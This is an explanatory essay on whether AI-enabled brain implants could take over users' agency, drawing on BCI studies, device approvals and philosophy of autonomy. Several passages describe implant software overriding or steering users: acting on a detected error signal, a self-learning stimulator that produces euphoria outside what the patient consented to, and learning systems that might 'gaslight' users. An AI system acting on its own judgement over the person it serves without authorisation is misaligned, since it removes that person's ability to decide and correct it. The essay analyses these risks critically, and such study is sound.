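# Could AI-enabled brain implants take over a person's agency?

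## What brain implants read, change and decide

A brain implant is an electronic device that surgeons place in the brain, on its surface or in a blood vessel beside it. Some implants record the activity of nerve cells, some change that activity with electrical current, and a few do both. Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which get most of the news coverage, record brain activity and turn it into commands that control, for example, a cursor, a robotic arm or a synthetic voice. Most people who have received a BCI were paralysed, usually by a spinal injury, a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Deep brain stimulators are much more common, and send current into the brain to treat disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Engineers are now adding AI to both types to interpret brain signals and, in some designs, to decide what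 the device does next.

### From an attempted movement to a moving cursor

Noland Arbaugh has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. In January 2024 he became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded to build BCIs. The journalist Ashlee Vance describes in *The Merge* how a surgeon removed a circle of skull and a robot sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into Arbaugh's motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends commands for movement. His injury blocks those commands from reaching his muscles, but the cells that produce them still fire when he tries to move his hand.

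When a nerve cell fires, it produces a brief voltage spike that an electrode can detect if it is close enough. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (Dohle, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 112 studies of BCIs for people who had lost movement or speech. About 70% of the studies used microelectrode arrays, most often a silicon grid of 96 electrodes that penetrates the cortex and can detect single cells. Other teams place a sheet of electrodes on the brain's surface or a stent fitted with electrodes in a vein. Those designs don't penetrate brain tissue, but they detect only the combined signal of many cells. Even a thousand electrodes record from only a tiny fraction of the cells involved in moving a hand.

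So the system has to estimate, and the software that does this is the decoder. It takes the recorded activity and computes what the person is probably trying to do or say. For a cursor, the simplest decoder is a weighted sum. Every few hundredths of a second the software counts the spikes on each electrode, which gives a list of firing rates r₁, r₂, … rₙ, and computes the cursor's horizontal speed as

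v = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ + b

where b is a constant, and a second sum of the same form gives the vertical speed. The weights come from a calibration session. The person watches a target move around the screen and imagines following it, and a fitting procedure finds the weights under which the firing rates best reproduce the target's motion. If a cell fires faster whenever he attempts to move right, its electrode gets a large positive weight in the horizontal sum. If it fires the same way in every direction, the weight ends up near zero. Many newer decoders replace the sum with a neural network, which can capture more complicated relations but is much harder to inspect. In either case the fit assumes that the person really was trying to follow the target, and it goes stale as electrodes shift and signals change, so research teams recalibrate.

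Then the cursor moves, and the person sees where it went and corrects it. This last step lets a mediocre decoder work. If the cursor steadily drifts left, the person can learn to compensate by pushing right, as a driver does with a car that pulls to the left. But this only works for errors the person sees in time to correct.

The same loop of reading, decoding and acting also controls other devices. Dohle and colleagues found that, in publications since 2020, the most common use was controlling computers and other digital devices (29%), followed by decoding speech (19%) and controlling robotic limbs or exoskeletons (17%). The fastest speech system in their review reached 78 words a minute with a 1,024-word vocabulary, compared with about 36 words a minute for typing on a smartphone and about 160 for conversation.

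### Reading, stimulating, or both

Arbaugh's implant only reads brain activity. So does NEO, a device from the Shanghai company Neuracle for people who cannot grasp objects. Its electrodes sit outside the dura, the tough membrane around the brain. When the wearer tries to close a hand, software detects the attempt and an air-driven glove closes the fingers. The implant puts no current into the brain, so it can influence the wearer's thinking only in ordinary ways, through sight, touch and habit.

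In conventional deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places electrodes in a specific region deep in the brain and connects them, by cables under the skin, to a pulse generator in the chest. The generator delivers a continuous signal whose frequency, pulse width and amplitude are set in advance, as *Deep brain stimulation for the treatment of Alzheimer’s disease* explains, and the patient or doctor can change those settings with an external controller. The device does not adjust the pulses to brain activity, so they stay the same whether the patient's symptoms have eased or are at their worst.

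A closed-loop device measures brain activity and adjusts its own stimulation in response, without the person having to command each change. The main example on the market is adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Medtronic (2025), the largest maker of stimulators, launched it in the United States after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it. The same electrodes stimulate the brain and record a rhythm that tends to strengthen as symptoms worsen, and the stimulator raises or lowers its current to match.

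Medtronic calls its rollout of adaptive stimulation the largest commercial launch of BCI technology ever, citing more than 40,000 people with a compatible implant. The claim is somewhat overstated. An adaptive stimulator is not a BCI in the usual sense, because the wearer issues no commands, and most of those 40,000 people had the hardware without the adaptive feature. Medtronic later put the number who had received adaptive stimulation at roughly 2,000.

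You can't always tell from the hardware which kind of implant a person has. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* describes four men in a University of Pittsburgh trial who each have two electrode arrays in the motor cortex and two in the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. Current through the somatosensory arrays can produce a sensation of touch, so in principle a user could feel what a robotic hand touches. The German company CorTec went further in June 2026. Its chief executive told Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, that a man whose implant was stimulating his cortex to help him recover from a stroke had also used it to control a computer. The chief executive believed this was the first time one implant had done both in the same patient.

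### Four places where AI can enter

The most obvious place for AI in a brain implant is the decoder. Synchron, a New York company whose implant sits in a blood vessel over the motor cortex, is working with the chip maker NVIDIA on foundation models of brain activity, large models that learn general patterns from many hours of recordings and then adapt to a particular brain. Its chief executive, Tom Oxley, says in Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* (November 2025) that these models are extracting usable signals from what his team had taken for noise. Maryam Shanechi, an engineer at the University of Southern California who also builds such models, is more cautious. "It's not magic," she told the magazine. A decoder can only pick out what its training data allow, and recordings from inside human heads are hard to obtain.

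AI can also complete a command that the decoder has only partly recovered. In predictive typing, for example, the person selects a few letters and the software offers the word. Its contribution is already hard to separate from the person's own performance. When Dohle and colleagues compared communication speeds across studies, they used each participant's best figure even where predictive typing had helped to produce it. The chatbot Grok suggests and drafts replies for a Neuralink volunteer who cannot speak, and with its help he keeps up a normal conversational pace. Speech implants raise the same issue, since a language model often helps to pick the words. Engineers use the term "shared control" when the final action depends on both the person's signals and a program's estimate of the goal.

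The program can also choose an action for the person. In unpublished work, Synchron's researchers could detect an error signal just before a user selected the wrong option on a screen, slightly before the user was aware of the mistake. The system could use that signal to cancel the selection, or to make the one it computes the user wanted. Oxley acknowledges that this would mean acting on the user's behalf, and says the company has not yet decided what to do with the finding. The Pittsburgh trial is working on a related idea for movement, using motor cortex activity that comes before an error to reduce the error. Matt Angle, who runs the BCI company Paradromics, describes an "interesting dial" that lets users trade agency for speed. He does not know whether people who turn it far towards speed will feel that the action was not theirs, or will come to feel that it was what they had wanted.

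The last place where AI could enter is in setting the stimulation. Today's adaptive stimulators hardly need AI. A clinician sets thresholds for the strength of a brain rhythm, and the current goes up or down as the rhythm crosses them. Shanechi's group is working towards a system that would need AI, one that tracks the neural signs of a psychiatric illness, stimulates, measures how the brain responds and tailors the next round to that patient. This is a different sort of power from the other three, because the program changes the activity of the brain that would have to notice something was wrong. A decoder or a drafting program works on signals that have already left the brain, and its errors show up on a screen or in a sentence.

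### Who has these devices in late 2026

Until this year nobody could get an implanted BCI outside a trial. On 13 March 2026 China's National Medical Products Administration approved NEO, the first invasive BCI that any regulator has cleared for sale. The approval covers people aged 18 to 60 who have quadriplegia from a spinal cord injury in the neck and cannot grasp, according to Gong (2026), in *World's First BCI Device Registration Approved*. It rests on a trial with 32 patients. All of them improved at grasping, according to Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026), though the university's own hospital led the trial. The hospital's president later gave a more informative figure: a year after surgery, 81.3% of participants had significantly better use of their arms and hands without wearing an assistive device, according to Yicai Global's *China’s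 Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*. Surgeons implanted the first commercial unit on 13 July and had implanted 14 by 5 December.

Counting everyone with an implanted BCI is harder. The usual figure, from Scientific American, is roughly 90 people over two decades as of November 2025. Dohle and colleagues had found 80, of whom 23 appeared only in sources such as press releases, conference talks and emails. The total depends heavily on the reviewer's criteria. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites one review with 67 participants and another, with looser criteria, that included 214.

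The totals near 90 are now out of date, mostly because of China. Hong Bo, chief scientist at the Lingang Laboratory in Shanghai, said in November 2026 that about 120 people in China still had a BCI implanted more than a month earlier (澎湃新闻, *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* ["This is the first year of clinical use for BCIs in China"], 2026). Neuralink reports more than 30 participants, and Synchron had 10 a year ago. Those figures add up to at least 160 people, not counting the older university trials in America and Europe. The trade publication 脑机新声 (2026), in *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人*, rightly warns against treating Hong's 120 as customers, since nearly all of them received their implants in studies.

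In November 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA would let it begin LINK, a pivotal trial, which is the late-stage study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has not approved the implant itself, which remains experimental.

| Device | Where the electrodes sit | Stage | People implanted | Source |
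|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO (Neuracle, China) | Outside the dura | Approved in China, March 2026 | 32 in the trial, 14 commercially | Fudan University; Yicai Global |
| Beinao-1 (NeuCyber, China) | Outside the dura | Trial enrolment complete; application planned for 2027 | More than 40 | 澎湃新闻 |
| StairMed's implant (China) | Inside the cortex | Long-term implants in people | 42 | 澎湃新闻 |
| N1 (Neuralink, US) | Inside the cortex | Pivotal trial allowed, November 2026 | More than 30 | Silverman |
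| Synchron's implant (US) | In a vein over the cortex | Initial trials done; pivotal trial under discussion in November 2025 | 10 | Scientific American; 脑机新声 |

*Beyond Innovation* (Pateraki and Gilbert, 2026) gives an estimate of 250,000 deep brain stimulation users worldwide, more than a thousand for every person with an implanted BCI. Deep brain stimulation is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, essential tremor and dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions. It is still experimental for depression, anorexia and addiction. Implants that can directly alter brain activity are therefore already common, but nearly all of them run on fixed settings. Implants that rely on sophisticated decoding are rare, and most of them cannot stimulate the brain. A device that combined sophisticated decoding with stimulation would be new, though the case of CorTec's patient suggests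 that the hardware is not far off.

There is also little evidence about what BCIs do for the people who have them. Only 17.9% of the studies Dohle and colleagues reviewed measured a clinical outcome, while 69.6% measured how well the decoder performed. There are some long records of everyday use, including Xing and colleagues' account of a woman in Utrecht who used her implant at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way of starting a conversation.

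### What the companies say they are for

For now the stated aims are medical. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists active studies on controlling a computer or robotic arm and on decoding words, and an upcoming one on restoring vision. Seven people have joined Neuralink's trial at University College London Hospitals. The study's leaders there say the technology offers people with severe paralysis "a renewed sense of independence, agency, and connection with the world", according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. That is a fair description for someone who, like Arbaugh, could previously work a computer only with a stick held in the mouth.

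The developers' longer-term aims go beyond movement. Oxley told Scientific American that "whole-brain interfacing is going to be the future", and he and Angle expect implants in other regions to help diagnose and treat psychiatric illness. Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, says that all the developers hope to record from earlier stages of thought, before an intention becomes a command to the muscles. Richard Andersen's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology has begun to do this, recording from the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning, while a volunteer played blackjack. The team found some cells that tracked the running total of the hand and others that became active when the player decided whether to take another card.

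Musk's ambition goes further. According to Vance, Musk sees patients like Arbaugh as the beginning of a future in which humans and machines become one. The dispute is over whether a person joined to an AI would still decide what they do, say and want, or whether the AI could replace their judgement without their agreement and without any way for them to correct it.

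## What it would mean to lose one's agency to a device

Agency, autonomy, control and free will are different things, and a device can give a person more of one while taking away some of another. Critics of brain implants warn that users could lose any of these, but often treat them as if they were all the same.

### Agency, autonomy and takeover

Agency is the capacity to act for one's own reasons and to guide, stop or change what one does. *Mapping the Dimensions of Agency* (Schönau, Dasgupta and colleagues) defines it more briefly as the capacity to enact one's intention on the world. By either definition, a paralysed person who learns to move a robotic arm has gained agency. Agency differs from the sense of agency, which is the feeling of being the one who caused an action. *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) gives the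 example of a patient with Parkinson's disease who moves better with an implant but feels alienated from it. Although she can do more than before, she feels less that she is the one doing it.

Autonomy requires more than agency. Autonomous people govern themselves by values and decisions that they accept, on reflection, as their own. A compulsive gambler can place bets deliberately and skilfully, and so has agency, while wishing they could stop. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, divide autonomy into decisional autonomy, which is deciding in the light of one's own desires and plans, and practical autonomy, which is being able to carry those plans out. Interviewers have to be careful with the word because, as *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* points out, a patient may take "autonomy" to mean independence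 when the investigator means self-determination.

Pugh and colleagues imagine a man called Alex, whose stimulator controls his Parkinson's disease until a hacker switches it off. Alex can no longer do much of what he wants, but he still makes up his own mind. A real Dutch patient had nearly the opposite problem, because stimulation restored his movement but caused mania that did not respond to treatment. While he was competent to decide, his doctors asked him to choose between continuing the stimulation, which meant committal to a psychiatric ward, and spending the rest of his life in bed. He chose the stimulation. Pugh and colleagues compare him to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without swimming to his death. The patient made an autonomous decision to give up much of his capacity to make such decisions later, because being able to move mattered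 more to him.

A takeover is narrower than a loss of agency or autonomy. It happens when a machine's judgement determines what a person does, says or wants, without their authorisation and in a way they cannot correct. The Dutch patient's mania was not a takeover, since he had agreed to the stimulation and no program was deciding anything. Alex's case isn't one either, because the judgement is the hacker's rather than a machine's.

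Schönau and colleagues describe a more borderline case. Armando, also invented, has ALS and communicates through a BCI that can produce a few dozen words and ideas. His friend Sam turns up unannounced. Armando doesn't want company and thinks of selecting "friend" and "leave", then decides that this would be unkind and chooses "TV" and "sit" instead. The device outputs "leave" and "friend" anyway. For a moment, the decoder's output has determined what Armando said, against his decision. He then selects "error" and repeats the invitation, so Sam is a little hurt but knows what Armando meant. It would be a takeover if Armando had no way to select "error" and the decoder kept producing words he had decided against.

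The takeover is a hijacking when the device achieves it by directly changing the brain activity that gives rise to choices, desires or thoughts. Tesink and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient, X, who has a closed-loop implant for depression. She agrees to a self-learning program that will adjust the stimulation, and her doctors tell her that it will work on the serotonin system, as her antidepressants did. Some months later, the program detects the start of a depressive episode and begins stimulating her brain's reward circuitry instead. The episode passes, but X is now euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself. She agreed to a device that adapts, but arguably not to this change. Whether it is a full hijacking depends on whether she can recognise what has happened and stop it.

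### Four things a user can lose

Schönau and colleagues divide agency in users of neural devices into four dimensions, and link each to something the user has to be able to do:

- **Responsibility** depends on intentional control over an action.
- **Privacy** depends on being able to negotiate who has access to one's information, decisions and body.
- **Authenticity** depends on keeping some continuity between one's past, present and future self.
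- **Trust** depends on being able to rely on one's own senses and judgement when some of the sensations come from a device.

They argue that a problem in one dimension tends to cause problems in the others. Rachel, another of their invented users, has a robotic arm that sends artificial touch signals to her brain. She shakes a visitor's hand and feels a gentle grip, but the visitor cries out in pain. She doesn't know whether to doubt the arm, her own handling of it or the visitor, who might be joking. If she can't trust the feedback, she can't be sure how responsible she is for the grip. A log stored on the device might show what happened, but it would reduce her privacy.

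The framework is useful for working out what has gone wrong for a particular user. It is less useful for detecting a takeover, because it mostly concerns how agency feels to the user, which Schönau and colleagues note can differ from what other people observe. Someone may become more impulsive after deep brain stimulation, to their family's dismay, without noticing any change. A user could be content on all four counts while a program made the decisions.

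### Desires a person endorses

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a different test in 1971. He argued that people have desires about their desires, and that a person's will is free when the desire that moves them to act is the one they want to be moved by. He called the wish to be moved by a particular desire a second-order volition. An unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to move him to act. When he takes the drug, he lacks free will because his will is not the one he wants to have, according to notes from Pomona College on Frankfurt's paper. A willing addict has the same craving but approves of it, and would do whatever was necessary to get it back if it faded, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*. Frankfurt also describes a "wanton", who has cravings but no view about which of them should move him to act.

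All three addicts take the same drug, so you can't tell from their behaviour which of them is governing himself. The same is true of people with implants. Stimulation that weakens a craving the user rejects makes the user's will freer, even though a machine caused the change, while stimulation that creates such a craving puts the user in the position of the unwilling addict.

The difficult case is stimulation that changes a person's approval of her desires as well as the desires themselves. Suppose patient X, in her euphoria, is delighted with her new impulses. They then pass Frankfurt's test. Pugh and colleagues call theories like his internalist, because the only requirement is that the person's desires survive her own scrutiny. Externalist theories also require a desire to have the right sort of history. For example, the person might have to be able to learn how she came to have the desire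 and not object.

Knowing how a desire arose doesn't settle every case either. Pugh and colleagues imagine Betty, who agreed to deep brain stimulation for severe anorexia and now wants to stop because she regards the illness as part of who she is. Her parents wonder about taking control of the stimulator. If they did, and Betty then wanted to eat and was glad that she wanted to, an internalist would have to count her eating as autonomous. An externalist could reply that she might well object to how she acquired the desire. But the same externalist might have to accept her refusal of treatment as autonomous, provided she embraces the process that produced it. Others would say that anorexia has damaged her competence to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* calls the line between influences that undermine autonomy and ordinary motives "extremely elusive", even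 though nearly everyone agrees that brainwashing undermines it.

A workable rule for implants is to count a patient's approval only if the device has not already altered the judgement behind it. This is why it matters that the Dutch patient was competent when he chose. But a patient's judgement can also be distorted without stimulation. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) note that the same man was depressed as well as disabled with the stimulator off, and *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* argues that major depression severely undermines autonomy.

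### The controller who never intervenes

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) attacked the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. His counterexample, now a well-known thought experiment in philosophy, comes close to describing a closed-loop implant.

Suppose a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to decide. Black can tell which way Jones is leaning, perhaps because Jones's face has always twitched before one choice and never before the other. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will make him choose it by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

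Jones could not have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt argues that he is just as responsible as if Black had never existed, because Black's presence had no effect on what he did. Frankfurt's replacement principle is that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise, and that was not why Jones acted. In a footnote he adds that anyone troubled by the human manipulator can substitute a machine programmed to do the same. Such a machine would monitor Jones for a sign and act if the sign appeared. An adaptive stimulator already responds to a brain rhythm in this way, though for a very different purpose.

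Philosophers still disagree about whether the example works. According to the "flicker of freedom" objection, set out in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, the device needs some earlier sign that Jones is about to choose differently. Jones could have produced that sign, so he did have an alternative, though a slight one, since it would only have triggered the device to overrule him. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* rejects the whole strategy, arguing that people who start from the common-sense principle have been given no good reason to abandon it.

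Agency as defined above includes the power to stop or change what one does. Jones has lost that power over this action, even though the implant never fires and he never tried to stop or change what he did. Frankfurt concedes that "What action he performs is not up to him." Jones still seems responsible for the action, and *Responsibility and Control* (1982) accepts that someone may be responsible without having control.

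The main reply to the thought that an idle implant is harmless comes from republicanism in political philosophy. Republicans hold that a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment. Goldwater summarises Philip Pettit, the leading defender of this view, as claiming that a dominated person can be unfree without being interfered with. On this view, Jones became less free when someone else gained the power to overrule him.

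Goldwater thinks this is a mistake, and that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference. An implant fits his account fairly well, since it would have to read Jones's brain constantly to fire at the right moment. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* reports another objection, from critics such as Gerald Gaus, that the republican view turns barely felt constraints into sources of unfreedom. If any possible interference counted, everyone with a pacemaker that a hospital can reprogram would be less free for having it.

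It seems better to ask who sets the condition for firing. Suppose two people have identical implants, neither of which has ever fired. One is a recovering addict who asked for an implant that would act if he was about to relapse, and who can have it disabled. The other doesn't know what would trigger hers, and the company that chose the trigger can change it. He has taken a precaution, while she has lost something, though it isn't yet a takeover because no machine's judgement has determined anything she has done. To detect her loss, you would have to know what the device would have done if she had chosen differently, which you couldn't learn by watching her.

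### The case that an implant could take over

The worries in the literature can be assembled into one argument:

1. An implant can act on brain activity that the person has not endorsed, or change that activity.
2. This will sometimes settle what the person does, says or wants.
3. The person often could not tell.
4. The system's aims can differ from the person's.
5. The person could not readily correct the system or switch it off.

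Therefore an implant could put a machine's judgement in place of the person's own.

Armando's unwanted "leave" illustrates how a device could act on brain activity the person has not endorsed. He thought the word but had decided against saying it. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) predicts the same problem with movement once AI agents mediate between a user's brain signals and the world. Such a system could start a movement based on brain patterns before the user had consciously committed to it. Changing the activity, the other half of premise 1, requires a device that stimulates the brain.

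On premise 2, *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a robotic arm that reaches its target because the assistance software largely controls its path. This raises the user's score, but the score doesn't show how little the user contributed. The user may also be unaware of this, which is relevant to premise 3.

Lyreskog and colleagues take premise 3 further. They observe that people often explain their choices after making them, and suggest that a learning system could adapt to these explanations as well as to the choices. It would then steer people towards options they could easily justify. They ask whether users risk being "gaslighted" by such a system, since a person who can give a good reason for a choice has no cause to suspect that the choice came from somewhere else.

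Premise 4 doesn't require the device to have malice or anything like a mind. Patient X's implant was meant to prevent depression. Euphoria prevented it, so the stimulation worked by the program's measure of success. X wanted her depression treated, but she also wanted to remain able to run her life, and the measure didn't include that.

Tesink and colleagues doubt that an off switch is enough to answer premise 5, because X and her doctor may both be able to turn the device off without knowing that they have a reason to. The program's calculations are opaque to them, and they may learn of the effect only after it has happened. Requiring a doctor's approval for each new kind of stimulation would help, but could be too slow when the aim is to stop a seizure or an acute episode. Some users also have few ways to object. Someone who can communicate only through the implant would have to use it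 to complain about it. *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability* (2016) notes that the intended users of BCIs are often severely paralysed, which makes them particularly vulnerable.

A weakness of the argument is that it needs all five premises to be true of the same device at the same time, while the examples that make each one plausible come from different devices. Armando's BCI misread him, but he noticed the error and corrected it. The assisted robotic arm hides the user's contribution, but it is designed to reach the object the user wants. Only patient X's implant, which nobody has built, comes close to satisfying all five.

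### The case against

The most immediate objection is that implants give people back the ability to act. If a man cannot move or speak, his injury and whoever is looking after him already settle most of what he does. This is an objection to premise 2, because much of what a BCI settles is whether the person's own decision has any effect. Stimulation can also help people make their own decisions. Pugh and colleagues note that it may strengthen a person's control over compulsive desires, or remove pain that was making it hard to think. Lyreskog and colleagues quote an epilepsy patient, whose implant warned of likely seizures, as saying that "with this device I found myself".

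Pugh and colleagues cite an observation by Marcello Ienca and Pim Haselager that someone with a hacked BCI could still have more autonomy overall than an equally disabled person without one. This is a strong reason to build implants, but it doesn't show that they are safe from takeover, because a device can leave its user better off and still overrule them on something that matters.

A more philosophical objection, which challenges premises 1 and 3, is that normal actions also have causes people neither endorse nor detect. Nobody endorses the brain activity that selects their next word or shifts their weight before they stand up, and hardly anyone could describe it. If such causes were enough to destroy agency, nobody would have any to lose. Walter Glannon, whom Tesink and colleagues quote, argues that sharing control of one's behaviour with a device is not fundamentally different from sharing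 it with the unconscious processes of a normal brain. Some philosophers go further and treat the device as part of the user. Tesink and colleagues explain that, on this view, the euphoria caused by patient X's implant would violate her rights no more than a memory that came to mind unbidden.

That conclusion is hard to accept, which suggests a mistake in the argument for it. The objection shows that premises 1 and 3 are harmless by themselves, but it doesn't affect premise 4. A person's unconscious habits grew out of their own life and usually shift as they learn. No company chose an objective for those habits, and no company can replace them overnight with an update.

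Defenders of implants also point out that people often hand over decisions. Rachel can't dress herself, so she tells her caregivers what she wants and they do it, which doesn't make her any less of an agent. If she chooses a cup and tells an assistance program to work out the finger movements, the program is carrying out her decision. This is an objection to premise 1, since she has endorsed the arrangement even if she hasn't endorsed each movement. It can also make premise 5 irrelevant, as in the case of Ulysses, who had asked to be tied up so that he could not free himself. Similarly, Pugh and colleagues say that if a patient has authorised someone else to control a stimulator, that control should not be called brainjacking, their word for the unauthorised control of an implant.

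Of the four objections, this one weakens the argument most, but it applies only to what X authorised. Tesink and colleagues compare X's implant to a surgeon who has permission to remove an ovarian cyst, notices spots that might indicate a non-life-threatening disease, and carries out a further procedure without asking. The patient's consent to the first operation did not cover the second. Consent to a program that learns is even vaguer, because nobody knows at the time of signing what it will learn to do.

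A final objection is that present devices are too crude to take over a person's agency. Armando's few dozen words are not enough for a program to take over his side of a conversation unnoticed, and a stimulator that acts on a whole region of the brain can't insert a particular opinion. This counts against premise 2, and also against premise 3, because clumsy interference is usually easy to spot. It is a good reason to doubt that a takeover is happening now, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could happen, since engineers are working to make the devices less crude. A device can also do harm without much precision. The current that made the Dutch patient manic carried no message, yet it changed what he wanted to do.

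## Feeling in control and being in control

Premise 3 of the argument for takeover was that a person often could not tell when a device was controlling what they did. The sense of agency is easier to fool than it seems. Most people would expect to notice a device's control, because they seem to know directly whether they moved their own hand. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) gives the example of the buttons at pedestrian crossings. A survey in New York found that most of them do nothing, because timers change the lights, yet most people who press them never realise.

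### Where the feeling comes from

Psychologists have two main accounts of the sense of agency. According to the comparator model, it is a by-product of how the brain controls movement. When you close your hand, your brain sends a command to the muscles and keeps a copy. It uses the copy to predict what the movement will look and feel like, then compares the prediction with the signals from your eyes, skin and joints. If the two match, you feel that you made the movement, and if they don't, it seems to have come from somewhere else. This would explain why people can't tickle themselves, since the brain predicts the touch and turns down the sensation.

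The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people infer after acting whether they caused the action. Nobody has conscious access to the processes that move their muscles, so they rely on circumstantial evidence. They feel that they caused an action if the thought of it came just before it, fits it, and is the only apparent plausible cause. If Wegner is right, when a machine does what you were about to do, at about the right moment, you would feel that you had done it yourself. On the comparator model, you might still sense a mismatch, provided your brain's prediction was precise enough.

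Moore and his colleagues favour a compromise in which the brain combines both kinds of evidence and relies more on whichever is more dependable at the time. When a paralysed man moves a cursor with a BCI, his hand sends back no sensation of having moved. He has only his intention and the screen to go on, so on this view he should depend heavily on what he sees.

### A cursor that moved at random

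*Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 15 healthy people and a BCI that read brain activity through scalp electrodes. Participants imagined clasping their left or right hand, and a decoder moved a cursor in the matching direction. They trained until the decoder was correct more than 75% of the time on average, and the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't reach that level. In the experiment, an arrow showed participants which way to move the cursor. After each attempt, they answered yes or no to whether they had felt in control of the cursor.

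On some trials the cursor followed the decoder normally. On others the program delayed the cursor's movement by up to 3.75 seconds, reversed its direction, or disconnected the cursor from the decoder and moved it at random.

In the first of two studies, eight participants reported control on 84% of trials with no delay and 58% of trials with the longest delay. When the program reversed the cursor, they reported control on 20% to 34% of trials, whatever the delay. In the second study, with seven other people, delays of less than a second made no difference. By contrast, people moving their own bodies can lose some of the feeling of control after a delay of 150 to 300 milliseconds.

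The random cursor is the most important test for premise 3 because participants could not affect it. They still reported controlling it on about 39% of those trials. The standard deviation was 27 percentage points, so some people were much easier to fool than others.

Whether people said they controlled the cursor depended on how much of the time it moved towards the target. They became as likely as not to claim control when it did so somewhere between 62% and 68% of the time, and this threshold was about the same whether the cursor was following them, lagging, reversed or moving at random. Once Evans and colleagues had accounted for the cursor's direction, the decoder's performance explained only 0.07% of the remaining variance in the answers. Reversing the cursor could even make people feel more in control if the decoder was misreading them, because the reversal sent the cursor where they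 wanted it to go.

This looks much more like Wegner's account than the comparator model. The 0.07% shouldn't be taken as a general constant, though. Training had already excluded people with poor control, which left less variation in performance for the answers to reflect. The participants were also new to a slow and unreliable device, so any prediction their brains made would have been vague.

### Sham control, and a study that disagrees

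Other researchers have gone further and removed the user's control entirely on most trials. In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) asked 30 healthy people to imagine squeezing their right hand while they watched a virtual one. On a third of the trials, the virtual hand closed when the decoder detected the imagined squeeze. On the rest, the sham trials, it closed about four seconds after a cue, regardless of the person's brain activity. Participants rated their sense of having caused the movement at 5.75 out of 9 on the sham trials and 5.57 on the real ones. When the researchers told them about the sham at the end, all 30 said they had been unaware of it.

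The similar ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because participants were told to treat 5 as the midpoint and use the whole scale. It is more striking that nobody noticed that 200 of the 300 trials were shams. The trick worked because the researchers had adjusted the real decoder to take several seconds, so even someone with real control could not have predicted exactly when the hand would close. A faster device would make the trick harder.

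In an earlier experiment, people may have been slightly better at telling real control from a sham. In *Embodied neurofeedback with an anthropomorphic robotic hand*, Braun, Emkes and colleagues (2016) placed a gloved robotic hand beside the participant's own hidden hand. For the sham, they replayed the robotic hand's movements from the person's earlier session. The 21 people in the analysis described real control and the replay somewhat differently, and their skin's electrical responses also differed, but the researchers found no difference in performance or brain activity. When they turned the robotic hand so that its fingers pointed at the participant, people felt less in control of it, although their brain activity was moving it again. They also performed worse, so the feeling may partly have reflected a real loss of control.

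A device's appearance can also affect how much control its users feel they have. Ziadeh, Gulyas and colleagues (2021), in *Mine Works Better*, had 22 people pop virtual balloons by imagining a hand movement, using either a realistic hand or a pair of blocks. The hand felt much more like part of the participant's body than the blocks did, and people who felt this more strongly also felt more in control, even after allowing for how well the BCI had worked. A designer could therefore make users feel more in control without giving them more control.

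False success can also affect how well people perform. According to Ziadeh and colleagues, an experiment by Barbero and Grosse-Wentrup found that exaggerating people's success helped those who were doing badly but made those who had been doing well perform worse. Exaggerated feedback might therefore be a reasonable training aid for beginners but a bad idea for experts.

Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, dispute the idea that control of a brain-computer interface is an illusion. They ran two studies, each with about 30 people who used imagined movements to make a robotic hand press a key. Afterwards, participants rated how closely the hand's movements had followed their own will. Those whose brain activity the decoder classified more accurately reported more control, even though nobody had told them their scores.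 The decoder's score accounted for roughly 19% of the variation in felt control in the first study and 9% in the second (standardised coefficients of 0.44 and 0.30).

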